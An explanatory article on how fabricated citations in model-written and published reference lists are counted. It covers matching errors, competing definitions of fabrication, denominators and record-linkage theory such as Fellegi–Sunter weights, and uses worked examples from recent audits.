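# Measuring fabrication in model-written lists of citations, sources and other items

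## Why does counting fabricated items depend on matching?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer requests with lists of references, court cases, quotations or software packages. A list-valued output is an answer made up of separate items that a reader can check individually. Some items may be fabricated, meaning that they correspond to no real entity under a stated definition of identity. Researchers count fabricated items both in lists that models produce on request and in papers that people write with a model's help.

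Evaluators infer that an item doesn't exist when a search of a registry returns nothing close enough to it, because they can't observe non-existence directly. A registry is a collection of records of real things, such as Crossref, which holds the records that publishers deposit for their articles and books, OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, or the package index of a programming language. The count of fabricated items therefore depends on many decisions about whether an item and a record refer to the same thing, and mistakes in those decisions directly affect the count.

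*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark for list answers, gives a simple example in which a model names four items. Three appear in the reference list and one, "wonderlus", does not, so precision is 3/4 and "wonderlus" counts as hallucinated. It could still name something real, because the test only checks whether it appears on that list.

Lists of court cases have had the most public consequences. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, based on a public database maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin.

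Scholarly citations have nonetheless drawn most of the research, because they are the easiest items to check. Science has large public indexes and well-established citation practices. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) are drawn to citations because "a cited reference exists or it does not". Individual cases can be less clear. A feature in Nature (2026) describes a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted online without formal publication) that a researcher named Cabanac had posted in 2021. The citation gave Nature as the journal, and its DOI (the identifier that publishers assign to a work) did not lead to the preprint. Whether this is a fabricated item or a garbled reference to a real one depends on which of the competing definitions is used.

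### One reference through a check

A paper at IJCAI 2021, an AI conference, cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane, from the same conference in 2019. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) came across this reference when they ran a program called CiteVerifier over 56,381 conference papers.

The program first extracts the reference list from the PDF, where hyphens, odd fonts and scanning errors can damage the text. It then parses each reference into authors, title, venue and year. CiteVerifier uses GROBID, an open-source parser, for this step, and a language model when GROBID fails. The next step, candidate retrieval, finds the few registry records that the program will compare with the item. CiteVerifier searches by title, first in a store of its own earlier results, then in a copy of the computer-science bibliography DBLP, then on Google Scholar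 and finally on the open web.

In the comparison stage, CiteVerifier scores how closely each candidate's title resembles the cited one. It bases the score on the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. In the final decision stage, it accepts the reference if the best score exceeds 0.9 and flags it otherwise.

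The Kenny and Keane reference failed because the citing authors had shortened the title, which the program could not distinguish from a fabricated one. Searches in Google Scholar and DBLP returned nothing. Only a long search by hand found the paper, with the same authors and venue, under the title "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning", followed by a subtitle about comparing ways to weight features. Better retrieval alone would not have produced a match. The cited title has 42 characters and the published one, with its subtitle, has 150, so at least 108 insertions separate them. On the usual scale (one minus the distance divided by the longer length), their similarity cannot exceed 0.28, or about 0.55 if the subtitle is left out.

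Record linkage, the field of statistics that studies how to recognise records of the same person or thing, uses much the same stages. Its term for candidate retrieval is "blocking", and Binette and Steorts (2022) explain in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* that a pair of records left out at this step counts as a non-match without any comparison. A failed search, a badly parsed title and a real fabrication all produce the same output, an item with no match.

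In an audit of 111 million references by Zhao and colleagues, the share left unmatched fell with each round of checking, although the papers and their reference lists stayed the same. They first searched for titles in an index they built from the databases OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which left 4.9% of references unmatched. Using a language model to remove strings that did not look like academic references lowered this to 2.33%, and a second attempt at extracting the titles lowered it to 1.54%. A lookup in Google Scholar reduced it further. Counting every unmatched reference as fabricated after the first search would have given a rate more than three times as high as doing so after the second title extraction. Zhao and colleagues do not call even the final remainder fabricated, because some references failed to match long before language models existed.

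### Matches and links

An item and a registry record match if they refer to the same entity. A link is the evaluator's decision that they match, which may be wrong. If the procedure fails to link a real item, the error is a missed link, and it adds one to the count of fabrications. If the procedure links a fabricated item to a record, the error is a false link, and it lowers the count by one. Some of the literature, such as *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, calls these errors "missed matches" and "false matches".

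| The item is | The procedure | Name | Effect on the fabrication count |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | links it to its own record | correct link | none |
| real | links it to another record | link to the wrong record | none, but its details cannot be checked |
| real | finds no link | missed link | one too many |
| fabricated | links it to some record | false link | one too few |
| fabricated | finds no link | correct flag | none |

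Kenny and Keane's paper is an example of a missed link. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which audits survey papers, reports a reference that could produce a false link. The reference cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with the correct identifier from the preprint server arXiv, but the list of authors is invented and the title has "with GPT-4" added. İlter classes it as a chimeric reference, one that combines parts of real publications into a publication that does not exist. A program that checks only whether the identifier leads to a real paper will link this reference to Self-Refine.

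The table also lists a type of error that does not change the total. When a procedure links a real item to the wrong record, it still concludes, correctly, that the item exists. But if the evaluator then checks authors, year or page numbers, the comparison is with the details of a different work. Crossref's *Reference matching*, which tested the organisation's own matching software on 2,000 reference strings, gives counts for all these outcomes. Crossref held a record of the cited work for 1,194 of the strings. The best method linked 1,129 of them correctly, missed 58 and linked 7 to a wrong record; its mistakes included choosing a book instead of the chapter cited. Crossref held no record for the other 806, which were not necessarily fabricated, and the method linked 15 of those anyway. It therefore left 849 strings without a link, when the correct number was 806. The 58 missed links raised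 the figure, the 15 unwarranted links lowered it, and the 7 links to wrong records did not affect it.

Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, consider studies that count a person as dead if their record links to a death register. A missed link makes a dead person look alive, and a false link can make a living person look dead, so the errors may offset each other. If a dead person is linked to someone else's death record, their status is still correct, but the date of death may be wrong. A fabrication count works the same way, except that the evaluator infers fabrication from the absence of a link.

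### The flagged share

The share of items left without a link is the flagged share, and studies often report it as the fabrication rate. Its relation to the truth takes one line of algebra. Let f be the true share of fabricated items, a the missed-link rate among real items, and b the false-link rate among fabricated ones. Of the fabricated items, a fraction 1 − b stays unlinked, as it should. Of the real items, a fraction a stays unlinked by mistake. The flagged share q is the sum:

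q = f(1 − b) + (1 − f)a

Suppose a matcher misses 1% of real items and wrongly matches 30% of fabricated items to real ones. In 100,000 references from published papers, of which 100 are fabricated (f = 0.1%), it flags as fabricated 70 of the fabricated references and 999 of the real ones. The flagged share is about 1.07%, more than ten times the true rate. If the same matcher checks 1,000 references that a weak model wrote on request, half of them fabricated, it flags 350 fabricated references and 5 real ones. The flagged share is then 35.5%, well below the true 50%.

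Somewhere between these cases the errors cancel. Setting q equal to f gives fb = (1 − f)a: the fabrications that false links hide are then exactly as many as the real items that missed links add. Solving for f gives the crossover,

f = a / (a + b)

which is about 3.2% for this matcher. Below the crossover the flagged share overstates fabrication, and above it the flagged share understates it.

| True share f | Flagged share q | q divided by f | Share of flags that are right |
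|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.07% | 10.7 | 7% |
| 1% | 1.69% | 1.7 | 41% |
| 3.2% | 3.2% | 1.0 | 70% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 0.79 | 89% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 0.71 | 99% |

The last column shows precision, the share of flagged items that are fabricated. Recall, the share of fabricated items that the matcher flags, equals 1 − b, so it is 70% in every row. At the crossover, the total is correct even though some individual verdicts are wrong. Among 31,000 references with 1,000 fabrications, the matcher raises exactly 1,000 flags, but 300 of them are on real works.

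The two errors also differ in how far they can distort the count. The relative error of the flagged share, (q − f)/f, is a(1 − f)/f − b. False links can remove at most a fraction b of the true count, but the relative error from missed links grows without limit as f shrinks. A matcher that seems excellent can therefore give a badly wrong figure for published papers. This one would flag 1% of a collection that contained no fabrications. The same algebra applies whenever an imperfect instrument counts something rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the same expression and crossover for posts that break a platform's rules, and notes that when one post in a thousand is a violation, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand makes about half of the detections false.

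A miss rate of 30% is unremarkable for a citation checker, and a false-alarm rate of 1% is generous, though a procedure with several rounds of searching can do better than 1%. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested thirteen independent tools for checking citations, twelve of them language models that judged each entry without looking anything up. The tools wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of the valid entries and missed between 8.4% and 78.2% of the hallucinated ones. The thirteenth tool, which only tests whether a reference's DOI leads anywhere, had the lowest false-alarm rate (4.3%) and the highest miss rate (78.2%). With those error rates, the formula gives a flagged share of 4.3% when the true share is 0.1%, and 13% when the true share is 50%.

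A tool's error rates can change with the material it checks. Kim and colleagues found that the model GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of valid entries for papers of 2021–2023 and 75.9% for papers of 2024–2025. The formula uses each collection's own a and b, so an evaluator solving it for the true share needs error rates from the same kind of material.

Xu and colleagues used CiteVerifier in both settings, with a threshold of 0.9 each time. In published papers it flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million citations. Sixteen assistants then spent a month on clerical review, checking by hand whether each item referred to a real work. They found no trace of the cited work for 603 of the flagged citations (24%); most of the others were real publications, websites or code repositories. CiteVerifier also flagged half of some 332,000 citations that thirteen language models had produced on request, and in a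 random sample of 400 of those flags, 392 were correct. The flags were more reliable in the models' lists mainly because a larger share of those citations were fabricated. A sample of 400 accepted citations from the same lists contained no invalid ones, so the matcher inflated the count of fabrications in published papers but did not noticeably hide fabrications in the models' lists.

Other tools both flag sound references and miss faulty ones. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five programs on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of them fabricated or otherwise faulty. HalluCiteChecker, which searches local copies of three databases, flagged 20 of the 71 sound references and missed 15 of the 33 faulty ones. Its crossover, the share of faulty references at which the two errors would cancel out, is about 38%. The true share was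 close to that, at 32%, so the program flagged 38 references in total, only five too many, although more than half of those flags were wrong.

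## When does a wrong reference count as a fabricated one?

The true share f in the formula above depends on what counts as fabricated. Evaluators use different definitions, so one evaluator's count can be several times another's for the same references.

### From a slip to an invention

In mild cases, the cited work is obvious and one detail is off. Russinovich's *RefChecker*, the documentation of a program that checks references, gives sample output for "Attention Is All You Need", a well-known AI paper from 2017, before chatbots could have written its references. The program flags a 2016 work that the paper dates to 2017, and an author cited as "Minh-Thang Luong" but recorded as "Thang Luong", who is the same person.

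Other references have whole details missing or changed. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined reference lists in computing education research and found a citation of a brain-imaging study that left out two of its six authors, both from the middle of the list. They also found a chimeric reference, which gave the correct venue and DOI for a real paper, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", but credited it to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, three prominent researchers in the field who did not write it.

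In the most extreme cases, no part of the reference is real. A NeurIPS 2025 paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*, 2023. Xu and colleagues searched the main bibliographic databases for it and found nothing.

### What makes it the same work?

Most checks rely on the title, because titles are long and two papers rarely share one. But authors shorten titles, and wrong titles spread. Sixteen papers at three AI conferences cite AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, under a title it never had. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a peer-review website for conferences, gave this wrong title, and suspect the button is the source of the error.

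Author lists help distinguish works with similar titles, and they expose references like the one credited to Weintrop. But they work badly for committee reports. In Denny and colleagues' material, one paper credits *Computing Curricula 2020* to "CC Taskforce" and another credits the same report to four named people.

An identifier such as a DOI leads to exactly one record, but one wrong digit leads to a different record or to none. A correct identifier doesn't guarantee that the other details are correct, as the Weintrop reference shows. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, has a program that ranks the parts of a citation in tiers and assigns the citation one of five classes according to which parts match.

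The same work can also exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, which may differ in year, venue and identifier. An evaluator who checks references against only one version's record will mark correct references to another version as wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, accept the details of any version. Of the 997 papers they first sampled, 134 had both a preprint and a published version, including 44.8% of the quantum computing papers.

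### The definitions in use

Xu and colleagues use two definitions of a fabricated citation. Their program flags citations by comparing only titles. For published papers, two researchers then divided the 739 references that the assistants had confirmed as invalid into 136 with wrong details and 603 "ghost citations", which nobody could trace. For the lists that models wrote on request, every flagged citation counts as fabricated. A real paper with a badly garbled title is therefore classed as an error in a published paper but as a fabrication in a model-written list.

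Zhao and colleagues also look only for titles that do not exist, and they use "hallucinated" to mean the excess of unmatched references over the level before language models came into use. They accept a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title. The wrong title for AugMix has 220 citations there, so it would probably pass.

In *Fabricated citations* (The Lancet, 2026), Topaz, Roguin and Gupta define a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication. They first retrieve the record that a reference's PubMed number leads to and flag the reference if the two don't match. A language model then screens out differences of form, such as informally shortened titles. Finally, they search for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of these has the title, they count the reference as fabricated. If the work exists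 but the identifier belongs to another, they call it a "reference error". Their example of a probable error is "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", which stands for a real article with a much longer title.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) give more weight to authorship in *Phantom References*. They count works that do not exist and real works with substantially wrong author lists, but not differences in venue or year or minor variants of names. To apply "substantially", their program, RefChecker, uses a threshold. According to Russinovich, it examines a reference with three or more authors more closely when fewer than 60% of the cited names match. If two invented names are added to a real list of four, 67% of the names match and the reference is not examined further. Adding a third lowers the match to 57%, which triggers the closer check. Omitting authors never triggers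 it, because all the remaining names match.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) comes closest to judging each detail separately. Its program, CiteTracer, assigns one of twelve codes, which are grouped into three classes.

| Code | Class | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | real | every field matches the record exactly |
| R2 | real | differences of form only, such as initials or an abbreviated venue |
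| R3 | real | "et al." in place of part of a long author list |
| P1 | potential | a nickname or other variant of an author's name, such as "Kate" for "Katherine" |
| P2 | potential | a non-academic source, such as a blog post or code repository |
| P3 | potential | pages, volume, publisher or place that no source confirms or contradicts |
| H1 | hallucinated | a wrong title, whether paraphrased or invented |
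| H2 | hallucinated | authors added, dropped, reordered, replaced or invented |
| H3 | hallucinated | a wrong venue |
| H4 | hallucinated | a wrong year |
| H5 | hallucinated | an identifier that leads to another work or nowhere |
| H6 | hallucinated | pages, volume, publisher or place that a source contradicts |

An author can use the codes to see which field to correct, which isn't possible with a plain verdict of "fake". But the label "hallucinated" also covers slips that people have always made, such as a year that is off by one. The choice between P3 and H6 also depends on the databases, because the same false page number gets P3 if no database lists the reference's page numbers and H6 if one does.

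Denny and colleagues show how much the count depends on the definition. They applied an adapted version of this scheme to 828 references whose author lists seemed not to match the record, and coded 225 as hallucinations, most often because authors were missing. They then used a stricter test on those 225 and another 239 whose titles had returned no match, and found that only 30 of the 464 contained "verifiably fabricated" information.

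Of those 30, 13 were wholly invented and 17 had a real title with at least some false authors. Checking only titles would miss the 17. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge such cases as a limitation but consider them relatively few. The proportion in computing education, 17 in 30, may be too high because Denny and colleagues searched less widely for invented titles than for false authors. They followed up an unmatched title only if the reference appeared to cite a computing education venue.

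### Four references under six rules

The following table applies these rules to four references. The first is Kenny and Keane's 2019 paper on twin-systems, cited under a wrong title. The second is "Programming Is Hard" with its three false authors. The third is a real physics paper that is listed under *Physical Review A* but was published in *Physical Review Letters*. Rao and Callison-Burch observed this type of confusion in models' output. The fourth is "Adaptive watermarking". "Yes" means that the reference counts towards fabrication.

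| Rule | Wrong title | False authors | Wrong venue | Invented work | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, program's verdict | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Xu and colleagues, untraceable by hand | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, title unmatched | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Topaz and colleagues | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
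| Li and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |

The counts range from one to four, and equal counts can include different references. Xu and colleagues' program and Russinovich and colleagues' definition both count two references as fabricated, but the invented work is the only one included in both counts.

The reference to Kenny and Keane comes from a 2021 paper, so Zhao and colleagues would put it in the baseline they subtract. Under Topaz and colleagues' definition, it is a reference error if the screening model recognises the shortened title, but their audit would skip all four references because it covers only those with a PubMed number. Russinovich and colleagues' RefChecker will probably label the Kenny and Keane reference a likely fabrication if the web search doesn't find the real paper.

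### Invented papers and corrupted fields

A model can also get a real paper's details wrong when the user asks only for those details. Rao and Callison-Burch gave the titles and first authors of 931 real papers to three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a format many researchers use to store references. They judged nine fields in each of the 2,793 entries as correct, missing, partially correct, fabricated (with no traceable source), substituted (taken from a different paper or the wrong version) or not applicable.

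Of the fields that applied, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% missing, 3.5% partially correct, 1.8% fabricated and 1.0% substituted. Every requested paper exists, so "fabricated" here refers to a value such as a page range and never to a whole work. The closest thing to a fabricated paper is an entry that describes a different paper. Rao and Callison-Burch call this wholesale substitution and require at least three substituted fields. They found 14 such entries among the 1,372 with any error. Another 895 had only one or two wrong or missing fields, and the remaining 463 had three or more but didn't meet the test for wholesale substitution.

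Depending on the definition, the failure rate in this experiment is 0.5% (entries for the wrong paper) or 49.1% (entries with any fault, including omissions). The rule for judging a single field also affects the result. The researchers found 90.7% of author fields correct when they compared only the first author's surname, and 79.6% when they required every surname to match. Of the entries that failed only the stricter test, a third had incomplete author lists, 27% just wrote a name differently, and 23% listed largely different people.

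### The dispute over cause and intent

In January 2026 GPTZero announced it had found more than 100 hallucinated citations in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the company counted both wholly invented references and real papers cited with co-authors added or dropped, a paraphrased title, or initials expanded into guessed first names. The NeurIPS board replied that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since authors might, for example, have given a model "a partial description of a citation" and asked it to produce the BibTeX. Alex Cui, GPTZero's chief technology officer, said the company sometimes finds a real paper with about five non-existent authors added, and called these "mistakes that no human would reasonably make".

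The two positions are compatible, because Cui's point is about whether a model wrote the reference and the board's is about whether the authors had a real work in mind. Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment comes close to the board's scenario. About half of the entries had some fault, which supports the board on corrupted details. The experiment offers less support on references to works that do not exist, because the models seldom described a different paper. However, the models had exact titles and web search, and an author who gives a vaguer description to a model without search may well get worse results.

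A reference to a paper that doesn't exist isn't proof that a model was involved. A paper at USENIX Security 2022, held before ChatGPT's release, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference. Xu and colleagues checked the 2021 conference's full proceedings and didn't find it. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes, alongside careless use of AI. Publication dates are better evidence of model use for groups of references than for single ones. Denny and colleagues examined papers from 2021 to early 2026, and all the cases they could verify under their strict test came from 2025 and 2026.

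A definition that required intent would not work for counting, because a reference list does not record how each reference came about. Li and colleagues warn against treating bibliographic errors as evidence of intentional misconduct, and want a person to verify each flagged reference before any editorial decision.

### Units and denominators

Once the definition is settled, the evaluator has to choose what to count and what to divide by. If each item is fabricated with probability f, independently of the others, the share of lists of n items that contain at least one fabrication is

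p = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In Xu and colleagues' test of thirteen models, DeepSeek had the lowest rate of invalid citations, 14.23%. At that rate, 78% of ten-item lists and 99% of thirty-item lists would contain at least one invalid citation. The share of lists with an invalid citation is therefore comparable only between lists of similar length.

The same happens with published papers. The 739 references that Xu and colleagues confirmed as invalid are 0.034% of all the references they extracted, but they affect 1.07% of the papers, which is about 32 times as high. With an average of 39 references per paper, the formula gives 1.3%. The real figure is lower because invalid references cluster. 68 papers had two or more, and one had nine. In Denny and colleagues' material, a single paper contained seven of the 30 hallucinated references.

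A rate "per paper" can count either fabricated references or the papers that contain them. For early 2026, Topaz and colleagues report 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They also report that one paper in 277 had at least one, which is 36 papers per 10,000. Russinovich and colleagues report the share of papers with at least two likely hallucinated references, which excludes papers with only one.

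Averaging across models involves a similar choice. Pooling all the citations in Xu and colleagues' test gives a rate of 50.3%, while averaging the thirteen models' rates gives 53.2%. The second figure is higher because some of the least reliable models contributed fewer readable citations.

**Repeated items.** The wrong title for AugMix appears sixteen times, which is sixteen errors if we count every occurrence and one if we count distinct references. Counting occurrences measures how often readers meet a bad reference, while counting distinct references measures how many separate errors there are. Xu and colleagues found that real citations recur across repeated runs of a model more than invented ones do, so removing duplicates will tend to raise the fabrication rate.

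**Websites and other non-scholarly sources.** Scholarly databases do not list most blog posts, code repositories and news articles, so a checker will flag many real ones. Zhao and colleagues remove such references before counting, and Li and colleagues send them to a person under code P2. Xu and colleagues removed 490 by hand from the references their program had flagged, but left similar sources that the program had accepted in the total of 2.2 million. Removing these sources keeps real ones from being counted as fabricated, but then an invented web page never counts as a fabrication either.

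**Items that nobody could check.** Suppose a list of 100 references contains 5 fabricated, 80 real and 15 unchecked ones. The true share of fabricated references lies between 5%, if all the unchecked ones are real, and 20%, if none are. Leaving out the unchecked references gives 5.9%, which is right only if they are fabricated as often as the rest. Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, mostly websites, books and reports. An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so they could count one only if it was listed with another work's number.

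Unreadable output raises the same problem in tests of models. Xu and colleagues requested 375,440 citations, could extract 331,809, and based their rates on those they extracted. For ByteDance's model UI-TARS, 21% of the extracted citations were valid, which is only about 8% of the number requested. The 8% shows how often a request produced a usable citation, while the 21% covers only citations that a user could read.

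## What does record-linkage theory say about deciding that two records are the same?

After evaluators choose a definition, they still have to decide whether an item and a record refer to the same work. Either can contain errors, and different works can share an author, a year or even a title. Statisticians first learned to weigh this kind of evidence when matching records of people.

In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues linked 34,138 births registered in British Columbia in 1955 to 114,471 marriages from 1946 to 1955, as part of a plan to study family size and hereditary disease. The records had no number identifying each couple, and about 10% of the links for live births contained some discrepancy. The computer compared a birth only with marriages in which both family names had the same phonetic codes as those on the birth record. It then added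 up the evidence from names, initials, birthplaces and ages.

Agreement between two records is stronger evidence of a match if it rarely happens by accident. Two records that both list a husband and wife born in British Columbia could easily describe different couples, but if both give Switzerland as the husband's birthplace and New Zealand as the wife's, they probably describe the same couple. Newcombe and colleagues divided the frequency of each agreement among linked pairs by its frequency among accidental pairs, then took the base-2 logarithm to get a score in what are now called bits. Each extra bit doubles the odds of a match, so 10 bits multiply them by about 1,000. The procedure found about 98.3% of the possible links, and 0.7% of the links it made were spurious.

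### Two thresholds

Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, turned this method into a formal theory. Comparing two records produces a comparison vector, written γ, which is a list of results such as "surname agrees, year agrees, venue disagrees". The m-probability, m(γ), is the probability of that vector if the records match, and the u-probability, u(γ), is its probability if they don't. The weight of the evidence is

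w(γ) = log₂ [m(γ) / u(γ)]

Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, relate m to a field's reliability and u to how well it tells records apart. A field full of typing errors has a low m and leads to missed links. A field with few possible values, such as the year, has a high u and leads to false links.

The evaluator links pairs whose weight is above an upper threshold and leaves pairs below a lower threshold unlinked. Pairs in between are "possible links" and go to clerical review. The thresholds follow from two error rates that the evaluator fixes in advance: μ, the share of non-matching pairs that the rule links, and λ, the share of matching pairs that it leaves unlinked. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given fields and error rates, no other rule sends fewer pairs to clerical review. They ranked all possible vectors by weight and showed that linking from the top gains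 the most true matches for the permitted number of false links.

An evaluator who tolerates more errors can merge the two thresholds into one and skip clerical review. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019) note in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* that the method with a single threshold is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

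The optimal rule doesn't depend on how many pairs match, because μ and λ are each defined within one group of pairs. Fellegi and Sunter point out that this changes if the aim is to minimise errors overall. The probability that a particular pair matches also depends on the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone compares the details:

posterior odds = prior odds × m(γ) / u(γ)

In bits, the evaluator simply adds the weight to the logarithm of the prior odds.

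The rate μ also differs from b, the false-link rate in the formula for the flagged share, because μ is a rate per pair and b is a rate per item. Suppose μ is 1% and the search returns ten candidates for each fabricated item. If errors are independent, 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of the fabricated items will get at least one false link. Newcombe and colleagues likewise expected spurious links to increase in proportion to the size of the marriage file.

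### Weights for a citation

The m and u values in this table are illustrative. The weight for a disagreement is log₂ [(1 − m) / (1 − u)].

| Field | m | u | Bits if it agrees | Bits if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Year | 0.9 | 0.05 | +4.2 | −3.2 |
| Venue | 0.8 | 0.01 | +6.3 | −2.3 |
| Title | 0.97 | 0.00001 | +16.6 | −5.1 |

A citation that agrees with a record on all four fields scores about +37 bits. A wrong title counts against a match about twice as much as a wrong venue. Simpler rules ignore such differences. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) treats a citation as hallucinated if any two or more key attributes fail to match, and *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) compares only titles.

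A chimeric reference might combine the author, year and venue of a real paper with an invented title. Its score against that paper's record is 9.9 + 4.2 + 6.3 − 5.1 = +15.3 bits, which favours a match by a factor of about 41,000.

In a registry of 100 million records, however, the prior odds that any one record is the right one are about one in 100 million, or −26.6 bits. This brings the total to −11.3 bits, or odds of about one in 2,400, so the evaluator should reject the link. With these values of u, about 50 unrelated records (100 million × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.01) would share the surname, year and venue by chance. The correct record, if there is one, would agree on those three fields and disagree on the title only 2% of the time.

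A reference to Kenny and Keane's twin-systems paper under a shortened title produces the same comparison vector as the chimeric reference. The surname, year and venue agree and the title doesn't, so it also scores +15.3 bits, even though the paper is real. No threshold can separate the two references, so the evaluator has to compare more fields or send both to clerical review. Adding the second author's surname, with the same m and u, would raise the real paper's score to 25.2 bits, just short of even odds.

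### Counting the author twice

Evaluators rarely compare an item with a whole registry. If a search by author returns ten papers, an evaluator might set the prior odds for each at one in ten, or −3.3 bits. Adding the chimeric reference's 15.3 bits gives +12.0, or odds of about 4,100 to one in favour of a match, so the reference that failed against the whole registry now passes easily.

This calculation counts the author's name twice. The search already used the name to exclude almost the whole registry, which is why the prior odds rose. All ten candidates have the right author whether or not they match, so m and u are both 1 for this field and its weight is zero. Murray (2016), in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering*, notes that a field used for blocking is redundant in the later comparison because every remaining pair agrees on it.

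Dropping the surname isn't enough, because the other three fields still contribute +5.4 bits, which combined with the prior's −3.3 gives odds of about four to one for a match. The u-probabilities for year and venue also need updating, because researchers often publish several papers in one year and return to the same venues. If 20% of the author's other papers share the cited year and 30% share the venue, agreement on the year adds 2.2 bits and agreement on the venue adds 1.4. With the title's −5.1 and the prior's −3.3, the total is −4.8 bits, or odds of about 1 to 28, and the evaluator correctly rejects the link.

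A synthetic file that Murray analyses shows how much a search changes the prior odds. The file has 10,000 records, 1,000 of them duplicates, and about 50 million possible pairs. Keeping only pairs with the same initials leaves 371,944, and requiring agreement on at least two of five fields leaves 34,896. No true match is lost at either step, so the share of matching pairs rises from one in 50,000 to about one in 35. The m-probabilities hardly change in such a search, but the two records in a remaining non-matching pair resemble each other more than those in a random pair do.

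The statistician Matthew Jaro suggested estimating u from all pairs, including those that blocking excludes, although Murray says this doesn't seem to be current practice. Jaro's approach is consistent if the prior odds also refer to all pairs, so it is a mistake to combine u-probabilities from the whole registry with prior odds from a page of search results.

Using prior odds of one in ten also means assuming that one of the ten candidates is the cited work, which can only be true if the item is real. If half the items in a list are fabricated, each candidate's average probability of being the cited work is at most one in 20.

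### Estimating m and u

Fellegi and Sunter propose two ways to estimate the probabilities, one of which uses the frequency of each value, such as each surname, together with known error rates. Agreement on a rare surname then counts for more than agreement on a common one, and a field missing from either record has a weight of zero.

Their other method uses only the observed patterns of agreement. With three fields there are seven unknowns (three m-probabilities, three u-probabilities and the number of matches), and the frequencies of the patterns supply seven equations. Later statisticians mostly fit the same kind of model with the EM algorithm. It assumes that the pairs are a mixture,

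p(γ) = π m(γ) + (1 − π) u(γ)

where π is the share of pairs that match. Starting from guesses, the algorithm calculates each pair's probability of being a match, uses these probabilities to re-estimate m, u and π, and repeats until the values settle. Nobody has to label any pairs by hand.

The resulting error rates are often wrong. Binette and Steorts report that linkage projects don't attain the rates they set in advance. They also report that staff matching the 1990 US census to a follow-up survey set the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs.

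One reason is that these methods usually assume conditional independence. They assume that an error in one field of a matching pair doesn't make errors in other fields more likely, and that one chance agreement in a non-matching pair doesn't make another more likely. This assumption lets the evaluator add up the weights of separate fields. Dasylva and colleagues say it has led to biased estimates, because real data often violate it. For example, first names and surnames are not independent.

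Citations violate the assumption too. A venue such as "Proceedings of IJCAI 2019" already contains the year. If records that agreed on the venue always agreed on the year, the joint u would be 0.01 instead of 0.0005, and adding the two weights would overstate the evidence by about 4.3 bits. Co-authors also often write several papers together, so records of different papers that agree on Kenny's name will agree on Keane's more often than one time in a thousand. The 25.2 bits calculated above therefore overstate the evidence.

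Fellegi and Sunter expected their method to work despite such dependence if the records contain enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a supporting comparison in which allowing for dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished records poorly but made little difference when they distinguished them well. Titles distinguish records very well, so dependence should matter mainly for items whose titles don't match, which are also the ones evaluators find hardest to judge.

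### Imitation

Imitation is a more serious problem for applying the theory to fabricated references. The usual u-probabilities describe how often unrelated records agree by chance. A language model learns to imitate real references, so the ones it invents often resemble real records for reasons other than chance.

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, compared 100 references that GPTZero had confirmed as hallucinated in NeurIPS 2025 papers with real records. Their program searched Semantic Scholar for each reference and scored it against the closest record. Title similarity averaged 62.4 out of 100. For the 78 references with readable author names, an average of 8% of the cited surnames appeared in the record. The year matched for 12 of the 82 references that gave one. The program passed six of the 100 references as real, all with title scores above 92.

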